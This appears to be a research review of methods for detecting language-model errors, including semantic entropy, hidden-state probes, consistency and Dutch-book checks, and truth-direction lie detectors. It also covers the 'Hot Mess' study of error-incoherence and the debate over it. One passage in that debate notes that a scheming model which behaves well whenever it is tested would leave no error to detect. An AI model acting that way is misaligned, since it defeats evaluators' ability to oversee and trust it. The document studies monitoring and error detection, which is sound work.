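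The grouping step can fail. A model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it answered "1998" on one attempt and "1 October 1998" on others. The method put these in separate groups and wrongly flagged a correct answer. Longer texts are also harder to compare, because two good biographies of the same person may mention different facts. The researchers split 21 biographies by GPT-4 into 150 claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. They then compared the claim with three new answers to each question. This detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was true.

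Generating ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as generating one, and the extra information can be small. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which mathematics problems Qwen3-4B could solve in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*. They used macro F1, a score that gives equal weight to both outcomes and is 1 for perfect prediction. Agreement among five answers scored 0.78 and semantic entropy 0.75, while the lowest token probability in a single answer scored 0.76. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the sampling methods, because a problem counted as solvable if just one of five attempts succeeded. If the model gave one right answer and four different wrong ones, its answers would disagree a lot, but the problem would still count as solvable.

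### Reading the disagreement from hidden states

A model's internal state during a single attempt may indicate whether repeated attempts would disagree. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) tested this by sampling ten answers to each question, computing their semantic entropy, and labelling the question "high" or "low". They trained a linear probe to predict the label from the hidden state of one answer. The training requires no answer key, because the labels come from disagreement among the model's own answers.

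The probes predicted the label with AUROCs between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and dataset. They did nearly as well from the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. Some of the highest scores arose because the biology dataset contains many yes-or-no questions. These allow fewer different answers, so a probe can do well by recognising the type of question.

Kossen and colleagues learned more about what the probes detect by adding to each trivia question a passage that contained the answer. Llama-2-7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates fell too, although it had not been trained on questions with passages. This suggests that a lack of information causes both the disagreement and the errors, and that the disagreement does not itself cause the errors.

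These probes detected wrong answers about as well as probes trained directly on correctness when both were tested on familiar datasets. On unfamiliar ones, their AUROC was 0.02 to 0.11 higher, an exception to the poor transfer that Orgad and colleagues found. Kossen and colleagues suggest that uncertainty is a property of the model, whereas correctness also depends on facts outside it, so a probe for correctness may learn quirks of its training set. Sampling ten answers was still more accurate than any of the probes. *SEReDeEP* (2025), which uses the probes on models that answer from retrieved documents, cites earlier papers that found a loss of about 10% of precision from using probes instead of sampling.

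The EigenScore keeps the ten samples but compares their hidden states instead of their words. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, a different team from the two Chen groups above, take the hidden state of each answer's last token at the middle layer. They then compute

$$E = \frac{1}{K}\ln\det(\Sigma + \alpha I)$$

where $K$ is the number of answers, $\Sigma$ is a table of how closely each pair of hidden states varies together, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The determinant, det, is close to zero when the hidden states are nearly copies of each other and grows as they spread in different directions. The small constant $\alpha$, set to 0.001, keeps the logarithm finite. With two identical answers whose hidden states have a variance of 1, every entry of $\Sigma$ is 1 and the score is about −3.1. With two unrelated ones, the off-diagonal entries are 0 and the score is about 0.

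The EigenScore had AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.84 on four question-answering datasets, with two LLaMA models and Meta's older OPT-6.7B. On SQuAD, where models answer questions about a passage, it beat a comparison of the answers' wording by 0.06 to 0.09. On TriviaQA, where most answers are one or two words long, the token probabilities of a single answer did slightly better than the EigenScore for all three models. The choice of layer mattered, as it did for CoCoA, and the middle layers gave clearly better results than the first or last ones.

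Chen and colleagues also ran SelfCheckGPT on TruthfulQA. It classified 74 to 78% of answers correctly, depending on how many examples were in the prompt, and the EigenScore classified 77 to 81%. These figures also depend on the rule for marking an answer correct. On one dataset, the EigenScore's AUROC rose from 0.76 to 0.80 when the researchers required a closer match with the reference answer.

Although the EigenScore uses hidden states, it measures disagreement between attempts, not conflict within one. The score would be high if the ten attempts reached different answers, even if all the layers agreed within each attempt. Newer methods try to avoid repeated sampling. *D-Score* (2026), which builds on the EigenScore paper, looks for signs of hallucination in the path hidden states take during a single pass.

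### Errors that never vary

All of these methods have difficulty with a model that gives the same wrong answer every time. Mistral-7B-Instruct came close to this when it repeatedly answered "Caerleon" to the question about a Welsh town. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that semantic entropy isn't suited to such errors, which a model may learn from false statements in its training data.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted self-consistent errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, using trivia and school science questions. An error was self-consistent if the model's most probable answer was wrong and 15 sampled answers all had the same meaning as that answer. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller models but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more, so self-consistent errors made up a larger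 share of their mistakes.

The exact count depends on how consistency is defined. A model that gives the same wrong answer with 95% probability will give it 15 times in a row only 46% of the time, so many nearly constant errors count as inconsistent. But the researchers sampled with fairly little randomness, which makes answers more uniform than they would be with more randomness.

Tan and colleagues then tested detectors on each kind of error separately, using the same right answers and the same number of errors in each test. The table gives the range of AUROCs across four models and two datasets.

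| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability of the answer | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| Asking the model if its answer is true | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Hidden-state probe, same dataset | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |
| Hidden-state probe, other dataset | 0.69–0.79 | 0.86–0.92 |
| Same-dataset probe plus a second model | 0.81–0.93 | 0.89–0.98 |

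Semantic entropy fails almost by definition on the errors in the first column. The researchers selected these errors because the answers didn't vary, so their entropy is close to zero, while at least some right answers vary a little. This failure is hard to see in the AUROC for all errors, which is the average of the AUROCs for the two kinds, weighted by how common each kind is. If a fifth of errors were self-consistent with an AUROC of 0.46 and the rest had 0.88, the overall AUROC would still be about 0.80.

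The hidden-state probes are more interesting because the definition of self-consistent errors doesn't determine how well they perform. They lose accuracy on these errors but remain well above chance, so probes can distinguish some confident errors from right answers when repeated sampling can't. As with other error probes, part of this accuracy may come from recognising hard questions. The probes also match or beat semantic entropy on many inconsistent errors, unlike the classifier in Farquhar and colleagues' tests. Tan and colleagues used a small neural network on the best layer, which probably explains much of the difference. Farquhar and colleagues took semantic entropy's lead over their classifier as a sign that arbitrary errors are a main category of mistakes, but the lead may reflect a weak classifier.

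Disagreement between models can reveal an error that one model repeats. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues therefore ran the answer through a second model and trained another probe on that model's hidden states. Adding this probe improved detection (last row of the table). Part of the benefit may come from using a more capable model. On Qwen2.5-7B's answers to science questions, a probe on Llama-3.1-70B alone scored 0.87, compared with 0.83 for the probe on Qwen's own hidden states.

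### The make-up of errors in reasoning models

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) examines how the balance between varying and repeated errors changes as models reason for longer and grow larger. The study came out of a research fellowship at Anthropic and was motivated by concern about misalignment. A model that consistently pursues the wrong goal would fail the same way each time, while a "hot mess" would fail differently on each attempt.

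They split a model's error on each question into two parts. Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is how far individual answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance:

$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{variance}_i}{\sum_i \text{error}_i}, \qquad \text{error}_i = \text{bias}_i^2 + \text{variance}_i$$

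The sums run over all questions. The version based on squared error is the easiest to work by hand. Take a question with options A to D, where A is right, and write each answer as a list with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. Suppose the model picks A in 60% of samples and B in 40%. A has no error and B has an error of 1² + 1² = 2, so the average error is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. The average answer is (0.6, 0.4, 0, 0). Its squared distance from the right answer is 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32, which is the squared bias. The remaining 0.48 is variance, so the error-incoherence is 0.48/0.8 = 0.6.

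| Answers over many samples | Error | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in 99%, one wrong answer in 1% | 0.02 | 0.0198 | 0.99 |
| Right in 60%, one wrong answer in 40% | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Random guess among four options | 1.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Same wrong answer every time | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |

A high value means that the average of a model's answers is close to correct and its errors are departures from that average. It doesn't mean that the model is erratic overall, since the nearly perfect model has the highest value in the table and random guessing scores lower than a model that is usually right. The study's main figures use a different measure of distance between probabilities, but Hägele and colleagues found similar patterns with squared error.

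The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models in the summer of 2025. The tasks were graduate-level science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU), 500 software repairs from SWE-bench, and questions about safety-related attitudes, such as whether the model would resist being switched off. They collected at least 30 samples for each question. For GPQA and MMLU, each model answered every question three times with each of ten sets of example questions in the prompt, so part of the variance comes from changes in the prompt rather than chance. For the software repairs, they recorded which of a program's tests each attempt passed.

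For every model and task, error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or, in the software tasks, the number of actions. Questions that draw long reasoning are usually harder, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. When they split these attempts at the median length, the longer half had clearly higher error-incoherence.

The effect of model size depended on difficulty. Hägele and colleagues sorted MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger models' errors were less incoherent than smaller models' on the easiest questions, but equally or more incoherent on the hardest, though the trend was noisy. The result for easy questions fits Tan and colleagues' counts from short factual questions. Scale seems to remove the errors that a model makes only sometimes, leaving mostly those it makes consistently. Larger models may still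 go wrong in many different ways on hard reasoning problems.

The study also examined why voting works. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, but bias stayed the same because averaging can't remove an error that appears in every sample. Averaging is also impractical for agents that act in the world, since actions such as deleting a file can't be repeated and averaged.

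### Form of failure and warning of failure

Error-incoherence describes failures that have already happened. It can't serve as a warning on a new question, because computing it requires both the model's finished answers and the correct ones. It also isn't a failure rate, as the 99% case shows. Its variance part can be computed without an answer key, but this part is the disagreement between attempts, which semantic entropy already measures.

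The study doesn't examine hidden states either, so it can't show whether internal conflict comes before errors that vary between attempts. A monitor could observe reasoning length while the model works, but length was a poor guide to failure among attempts at the same question. Longer attempts had almost the same accuracy as shorter ones, even though their errors varied more.

Longer reasoning doesn't clearly cause the variation either. When Hägele and colleagues allowed the models more reasoning, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. This is the closest the study comes to an intervention on length, and the result is mostly the opposite of what the correlation between longer reasoning and higher error-incoherence would suggest. Perhaps attempts that run into trouble become both long and unpredictable. The researchers looked for a visible sign of such trouble in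 Qwen3's traces by counting how often the word "Wait" appeared relative to length. More frequent use went with higher error-incoherence on MMLU but showed no clear relationship with it on GPQA.

### Criticism and replies

The most detailed criticism came from RobertM in the LessWrong post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. The "Hot Mess" paper at the time called its measure simply "incoherence", and RobertM objected that readers would confuse a ratio of errors with incoherence in the ordinary sense. A model with tiny errors, almost all of them variance, would count as highly incoherent but could still pursue a harmful goal effectively. RobertM also argued that as models grew larger, their errors mostly became more coherent or stayed the same, and that none of the experiments justified conclusions about future superintelligent systems.

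The researchers accepted part of this criticism. In a reply to *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, one of them suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name and agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results mean for alignment. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author, called parts of the accompanying blog post sloppy and took the blame. The paper now uses the term "error-incoherence". In the revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between model intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent, and call the result for long tasks their most robust finding.

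Sohl-Dickstein defended the paper itself, pointing out that error-incoherence rose with intelligence in two of its three tests of scale. But neither measured the errors of a working language model. In one, the researchers trained small networks, with at most 5 million parameters, to imitate a procedure for minimising a mathematical function. In the other, they surveyed 11 people about AI models, animals, famous humans and organisations. Some participants ranked these by intelligence and others by coherence. The remaining test, with Qwen3, gave the mixed result for easy and hard questions.

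RobertM also wrote that the paper assumes away models that scheme against their developers. Sohl-Dickstein replied that a scheming model would consistently reach an unwanted outcome, so scheming would show up as bias. That holds if the model acts on its goal during the test, but if it behaves well whenever it is tested, there is no error to divide into bias and variance.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* challenges the comparison between longer and shorter attempts at the same question. A short argument may justify only one or two of the options, while a long one can make several look plausible. Answers from longer attempts would then vary more because of how the questions are built, whichever model answered them. The hot mess paper doesn't rule this out, although the explanation fits poorly with the slight fall in error-incoherence when models had larger reasoning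 budgets.

*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure combines failures with different internal causes. An agent may lose track of an instruction it read thousands of tokens earlier, fail to look for information it needs, or weigh the relevant considerations wrongly. The post predicts that the first is the most common in long tasks, and that features representing the instruction would be active when the agent reads it but have little influence by the time it acts. It proposes testing this by repeating the instruction just before the decision to see whether the failure disappears, but reports no data.

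## Do logically incompatible judgements predict errors?

Repeated sampling can't expose an error that a model makes every time, as Eryılmaz, Bahn and colleagues (2026) also report in *Answer Disagreement Detects Unreliable Large Language Model Responses in Medical Question Answering*. But such an error may contradict the model's answers to related questions. For example, a model might consistently give a probability of 0.70 that a bill will pass this year and, when asked separately, a probability of 0.45 that it won't. These numbers can't both be right, because the two probabilities must add up to 1.

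### A sure profit

The guaranteed profit a trader could make from the model's prices measures the size of the inconsistency. A trader could sell two contracts at those prices, one that pays $1 if the bill passes and one that pays $1 if it doesn't. The trader would collect $1.15 and pay out exactly $1 whatever happens, for a profit of $0.15. If the prices added up to less than $1, the trader would buy both contracts instead.

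The profit shows that at least one of the two probabilities is wrong, but not which. If the real probability of passing is 0.70, only the second number is wrong. If it is 0.55, only the first is wrong, and if it is 0.60, both are. Probabilities can also be wrong when no profit is possible. For example, 0.99 for passing and 0.01 for failing are consistent, but they are wrong if the bill's sponsors withdrew it last week.

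A set of bets that wins in every outcome is called a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed that a forecaster is safe from Dutch books exactly when some probability distribution fits all the stated probabilities. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, turn this theorem into a measure:

$$\ell(p) = \max_{\sum_i |b_i| \le 1}\ \min_j\ \sum_i b_i\,(M_{ij} - p_i)$$

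Here $p_i$ is the model's probability for event $i$, and $M_{ij}$ is 1 if the event happens in outcome $j$ and 0 otherwise. The trader chooses the stakes $b_i$ to maximize the profit in the worst outcome, with negative stakes for bets against an event. The total stake can't exceed 1. For the bill, the best choice is half a unit against each event, which earns 0.075.

Andrews and Sarkar prove that this profit is also the distance from the model's forecast to the nearest consistent one, measured by the largest change to any one number. In the example, the nearest consistent forecast is 0.625 and 0.375, so at least one of the model's two probabilities must be wrong by 0.075 or more. Inconsistency sets only a minimum for the error, which may be far larger.

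### Checks without an answer key

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) looked for a way to find mistakes in models that outperform the people judging them. One model they tested was Leela Chess Zero, which plays chess better than any human. Leela rates positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). If a position has no pawns and no castling, turning or mirroring the board doesn't affect who is winning. In 200,000 such positions, Leela's ratings of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of cases and more than 0.5 in 0.09%. In a position from a master-level game, Leela recommended a blunder. It gave Black a 68% chance of winning before the move and 0% after it.

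GPT-4's forecasts were much less consistent. Fluri and colleagues scored each violation from 0 to 1 and counted those above 0.2 as strong. Strong violations occurred for 10.9% of questions paired with their negations, 12.5% of those paired with paraphrases, and 16.0% of forecasts of quantities that can only move in one direction, such as the number of people who have climbed Everest. The rate was 58.8% for Bayes' rule, which links the probability of A given B to that of B given A. Randomness explained less than a fifth of the strong violations on paraphrases.

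The researchers then told GPT-4 to work out the opposite question and answer both together. Strong violations on negations fell to 2.9%, but those on paraphrases rose to 17.3% and those on Bayes' rule to 68.6%. The rise on Bayes' rule may be chance, since that check used about 50 sets of questions, but the improvement on negations clearly didn't carry over to the other checks. The events hadn't happened yet, so Fluri and colleagues couldn't test whether the less consistent forecasts were also less accurate.

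### Inconsistent forecasters and inaccurate ones

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) could test whether logically incompatible judgements predict errors, because it used questions whose outcomes became known after the models' training data ended. It applied ten logical checks to models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, with and without written reasoning.

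Their version of the sure profit uses a market that pays traders for correcting prices. Moving a price from $p$ to $p'$ earns $\log p' - \log p$ if the event happens and $\log(1-p') - \log(1-p)$ if it doesn't. If the model gives an event probability $a$ and its negation probability $b$, the trader moves the prices to a consistent pair chosen so that the profit is the same either way. That profit is

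$$V(a,b) = -2\log\left(\sqrt{a(1-b)} + \sqrt{(1-a)\,b}\right)$$

For 0.70 and 0.45, the new prices are about 0.63 and 0.37, and the profit is 0.024. Paleka and colleagues counted a profit of 0.01 or more as a violation, which is roughly the profit for 0.5 and 0.6. The same gap gives a larger profit when probabilities are extreme. The pair 0.89 and 0.01 misses a total of 1 by 0.1, as 0.5 and 0.6 do, but its profit is 0.057. A second measure, which they call frequentist, is the number of standard deviations between the forecasts and what a consistent forecaster would produce by running many simulations and counting results.

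They compared these scores with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The table shows how strongly inconsistency, measured by sure profit, correlated with the Brier score across forecasters. The last row gives the same correlation for the error rate on MMLU, a general knowledge test.

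| Check | Prediction-market questions | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| "A or B" | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| "A and B" | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten checks | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| MMLU error rate | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The conditional check multiplies the probability of A by the probability of B given A, and compares the result with the probability of both. If a candidate has a 0.5 chance of being nominated and a 0.6 chance of winning once nominated, the chance of both should be 0.30. The conditional check predicted accuracy best, while the simple negation check failed to predict it on the news questions. Over all ten checks, inconsistency predicted accuracy only slightly better than MMLU errors did, so much of the link may exist because stronger models are both more consistent and more accurate. The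 frequentist measure did better, at 0.85 and 0.66.

Andrews and Sarkar found a closer match among 15 mostly newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. They gave each model 60 days of returns for an unnamed stock and asked 14 separate questions about the next day's return. The average sure profit per unit staked ranged from 0.002 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, and the models' ranking by profit correlated at 0.91 with their ranking by Brier score. Some of the newer models may have seen the outcomes in training, which would lower both their sure profits and their Brier scores and inflate the correlation, although withholding the stock names makes particular returns harder to recall.

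Repeated sampling would have missed most of this inconsistency. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer all five times to 95% of the questions, and averaging the attempts reduced the profit only modestly. The inconsistency also depended on irrelevant details of the prompt. Mentioning that the person asking had drunk coffee that morning increased the profit, and mentioning that the person's gut feeling was 70% increased it much more. Asking all 14 questions at once almost eliminated the profit.

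Both studies compare one forecaster with another, so they can help someone decide which model to rely on. They don't show that a model's inconsistent forecasts are less accurate than its consistent ones, which would have to be shown before inconsistency could serve as a warning about a particular answer. Consistency is also a small part of accuracy. One model in Andrews and Sarkar's tests was almost perfectly consistent, but no model had a Brier score below 0.197.

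### Making forecasts consistent

If inconsistency itself made forecasts worse, removing it should improve them. Paleka and colleagues tried removing it from GPT-4o-mini's forecasts by replacing them with the consistent prices that the imaginary trader would set. The new forecasts did better on the consistency checks used to correct them, but they did not reliably do better on other checks or become more accurate.

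*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the one behind the error probes) gives an example that shows why. A model gives a candidate a 0.40 chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 0.50 chance of winning by at least 5%. The second outcome can't be more likely than the first, and the smallest correction that makes the forecasts consistent sets both to 0.45. If the real probabilities are 0.50 and 0.40, both forecasts improve. If they are 0.40 and 0.30, the correction makes the first forecast worse, though it was exactly right.

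Even in the second case, the total squared error falls from 0.040 to 0.025. Moving to the nearest consistent set of forecasts, measured by squared distance, never increases the set's total squared error. But the only forecasts that improve may be those on questions invented for the check, while the forecast that matters gets worse.

Yuan and colleagues tested several corrections on forecasts by GPT-5.1 with web search. For each of 1,587 questions, another model wrote related questions, such as the negation or a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen. The researchers then trained a small Qwen model to read the forecasts and the reasoning behind them, and to revise the forecasts together. The table shows changes from the original forecasts. The Brier scores cover only the original questions.

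| Method | Brier score | Violations among alternatives | Violations of order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasoning | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Average of ten forecasts per question | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Nearest consistent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| Language model without the training | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

The last two methods removed every violation, but one slightly improved accuracy and the other reduced it. Without the written reasoning, the trained model's improvement shrank from 9.3% to 2.7%. This suggests that an inconsistency is most useful as a reason to re-examine the evidence. The training also rewarded accuracy directly, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to consistency.

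*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) reports a similarly mixed result for factual statements. Forcing a model's probabilities to be consistent raised accuracy from 52.7% to 61.2% on pairs of a statement and its negation, but lowered it from 50.0% to 46.8% on pairs of paraphrases. Training for accuracy can also improve consistency. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to forecast reduced its sure-profit violations on Paleka and colleagues' checks by 15%, but its consistency on negations got worse.

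### Using consistency to look for truth

The same logic can apply to hidden states. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) reasoned in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* that if a model represents which statements are true, that representation should give opposite values to a statement and its negation. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), looks for a direction in the hidden states that behaves this way, without being given the correct answers.

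CCS takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and writes it out twice, once answered "Yes" ($x^+$) and once "No" ($x^-$). It records the hidden state for each version and subtracts the average of all "Yes" versions or all "No" versions, so that the probe can't succeed just by detecting the last word. A linear probe then turns each hidden state into a probability $p$ that the text is true. Training adjusts the probe to minimise

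$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\big[p(x_i^+) - (1 - p(x_i^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x_i^+),\, p(x_i^-)\}^2\Big)$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, so a probe that always answered 0.5 would also make it zero. The second term penalises such a probe because it is small only when one of the two probabilities is low. The pair (0.5, 0.5) has a loss of 0.25, while (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) both have a loss of 0.01. The loss therefore doesn't determine which side stands for "true". Burns and colleagues evaluated the probe using whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy.

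Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, corrected for bias towards one option, and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct answers. The researchers also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. Most models weren't affected, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. In that case, the hidden states kept information that the model's answers contradicted.

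### Do truth directions survive the word "not"?

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested CCS and a method by Azaria and Mitchell, who trained classifiers on a model's hidden states for statements labelled true or false. Both methods failed to generalise in basic ways. The best-known failure is that Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers, after training on statements like "Paris is in France", couldn't reliably judge negated statements like "Paris is not in France".

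Levinstein and Herrmann also argued that such methods were unlikely to work for conceptual reasons, even if language models have beliefs. One difficulty for CCS is that truth isn't the only property that reverses under negation. A probe for what most people believe would also have a low loss, because people who accept a statement usually reject its negation. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) similarly notes that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the "Yes" and "No" versions, but that the next most prominent one need not be knowledge.

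*Truth is Universal* (2024) offers an explanation and a remedy for the failure on negated statements. It describes two directions in the hidden states. Along the first, true statements score higher than false ones, whether or not they contain "not". Along the second, true statements score higher than false ones if they are affirmative, and lower if they are negated. Suppose a true affirmative statement has the values (1, 1), a false affirmative one (−1, −1), a true negated one (1, −1) and a false negated one (−1, 1). A probe trained only on affirmative statements could add the two values. This would give 2 for true affirmative statements and −2 for false ones, but 0 for every negated statement. If the probe put more weight on the second direction than the first, it would reverse true and false on negated statements.

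Adding negated statements to the training data forces the probe to use the first direction. The probe then also separated true from false statements joined by "and" or "or", which it hadn't seen in training. A classifier built on this idea distinguished simple true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy, according to the Alignment Forum summary of *Truth is Universal*.

Later tests support this remedy within limits. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes carried over better to negated and combined statements in more capable models. In Mistral-7B, they handled negation on four topics but barely on a fifth. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* found that probes generalised much worse when judging a statement took a few steps of reasoning. Many of the errors a monitor would need to catch involve such reasoning.

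Truth directions also depend on whose view the model is expressing. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) asked three models to answer as characters who reject established facts, such as conspiracy theorists. They tested eight published probes on 8,916 responses. Many of the probes failed, especially at separating right from wrong answers given by the same character.

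These failures affect measurements of inconsistency as well as lie detection. If a probe rates both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true, the model may hold contradictory information, or the probe may not work on negated sentences. Until researchers have ruled out the second possibility, a count of contradictions in hidden states is weak evidence that the model is inconsistent.

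### The Consistency Dilemma

In forecasting, the more consistent models also tended to be more accurate. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, ICML 2026) found the opposite in medicine. The paper measured whether a model's judgements of its own output agree with that output. In one of its 12 tests, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes correct, then answers the rewritten question. In another, it gives an example of a concept and later judges whether the example is valid.

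The researchers ran these tests on ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and covered 491 concepts. They rescaled the scores so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They then turned to 215 mistakes that AI systems had made in simulated consultations and that physicians had confirmed, such as delaying emergency advice for a heart patient with chest tightness. For each model and each of 49 medical concepts, they calculated the share of related mistakes that the model repeated, $Y$, and fitted

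$$E[Y] = \text{logit}^{-1}(\beta_0 + \beta_1 A + \beta_2 C)$$

where $A$ is accuracy on medical exam questions about the concept, $C$ is self-consistency, and the inverse logit turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The estimate of $\beta_2$ was 1.116, so higher consistency went with more mistakes. The standard deviation of $C$ was 0.21, and a rise of that size multiplies the odds of repeating a mistake by 1.26. A model that repeated 30% of the mistakes would be expected to repeat about 35%.

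The result covers 440 combinations of model and concept, but far fewer independent cases. When Mancoridis and Hitzig allowed only for similarities within each concept, the p-value was below 0.000001. When they also allowed for similarities within each model, it was 0.036. Even 0.036 may be too low, because the standard correction is unreliable with so few models. The medical analysis left out Gemini 3 Pro, and 440 combinations over 49 concepts works out to about nine models. Four of these came from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, so the models aren't fully independent. With nine independent points, even a simple correlation has to exceed about 0.67 to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

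One of the 12 tests also accounts for much of the effect. In this test, a model writes a correct answer with deliberately incomplete reasoning and is then asked whether the reasoning is incomplete. Without this test, the estimate falls to 0.617 and the p-value rises to 0.236. The consistent answer is "yes", so a model that tends to agree would score well. Such a model might also accept a patient's own explanation too readily, for example that chest tightness is just anxiety. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they haven't fully separated consistency from a tendency to say yes.

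General ability could be another hidden cause. The exam questions are meant to control for medical knowledge, but the models answered 90% of them correctly on average, which leaves little room to distinguish stronger models from weaker ones.

The finding need not contradict the forecasting results, because the two kinds of study measure different things. Forecasts that break the rules of probability must contain an error, but a model can always leave out the same safety warning, and always approve its own advice, without contradicting itself. *Consistent but Dangerous* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) likewise warns that medical models that read images can seem reliable because they give the same answer when a question is reworded.

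Comparing concepts within the same model is most relevant to deciding which of its answers to distrust. In that comparison, the estimate dropped to 0.147 (p = 0.66), and a model's consistency on a concept had no detectable relationship with how many mistakes it repeated on that concept.

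## Does an incoherent picture of the world explain failure under changed conditions?

Researchers can check whether all of a model's directions through a city with a fixed street plan fit a single map, whereas in medicine nobody can list every fact that a model's judgements should fit. Vafa, Chen and colleagues did this check with taxi routes through Manhattan in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). They concluded that models with near-perfect directions lacked a coherent map and were fragile as a result. But in 2026, other researchers found an accurate map in the hidden states of one of these models.

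### Legal turns are weak evidence of a map

Vafa and colleagues turned records of taxi rides into driving directions. Each route gives a starting point, a destination, a series of turns such as "N" or "SW", and an end marker. The researchers trained models built like GPT-2 on these routes alone, without the real map, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One model trained on 2.9 million shortest routes. A second trained on 31 million "noisy" routes, which were the shortest after street lengths were randomly changed to imitate traffic. A third trained on 91 million random walks, which wander before they reach the destination.

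All three models gave a legal next turn almost 100% of the time, and 97% of the first model's routes were the shortest possible. A linear probe on the last layer identified the current intersection with 91 to 99% accuracy.

A program can make legal moves without any picture of its environment. Vafa and colleagues describe a version of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If the board has 1,000 rows, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because a column is rarely full.

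### Compression and distinction

When two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, any continuation that is legal after one is legal after the other. The compression test checks whether the model's predictions are consistent with this. Suppose "north, east" and "east, north" reach the same intersection on the way to a library. The researchers sample 30 complete continuations from the model after the first route, then compute the probability of each turn in them when they follow the second route. The pair passes only if every turn has a probability above 1%. If "west" appears in a sample and its probability is 5% after the first route but 0.2% after the second, the pair fails.

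The distinction test uses routes that end in different states. Suppose a street runs north from both the library and the station, but only a driver who starts at the library can go north and then east. The next turn alone can't separate the two places, but the continuation "north, east" can. Vafa and colleagues call the shortest continuations of this kind the boundary between two states. They compare the model's boundary with the real one:

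$$\text{recall} = \frac{|B_{\text{map}} \cap D_{\text{model}}|}{|B_{\text{map}}|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|B_{\text{model}} \cap D_{\text{map}}|}{|B_{\text{model}}|}$$

Here $B$ is the boundary and $D$ is the set of all continuations allowed from the first state but not the second, according to either the real map or the model. If the real boundary has four continuations and the model separates the states on two of them, recall is 0.5. If the model's boundary has five continuations and only two are real differences, precision is 0.4. In the compression test the two states are identical, so a single difference in the model's boundary reduces precision to zero.

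| Training routes | Legal next turn | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

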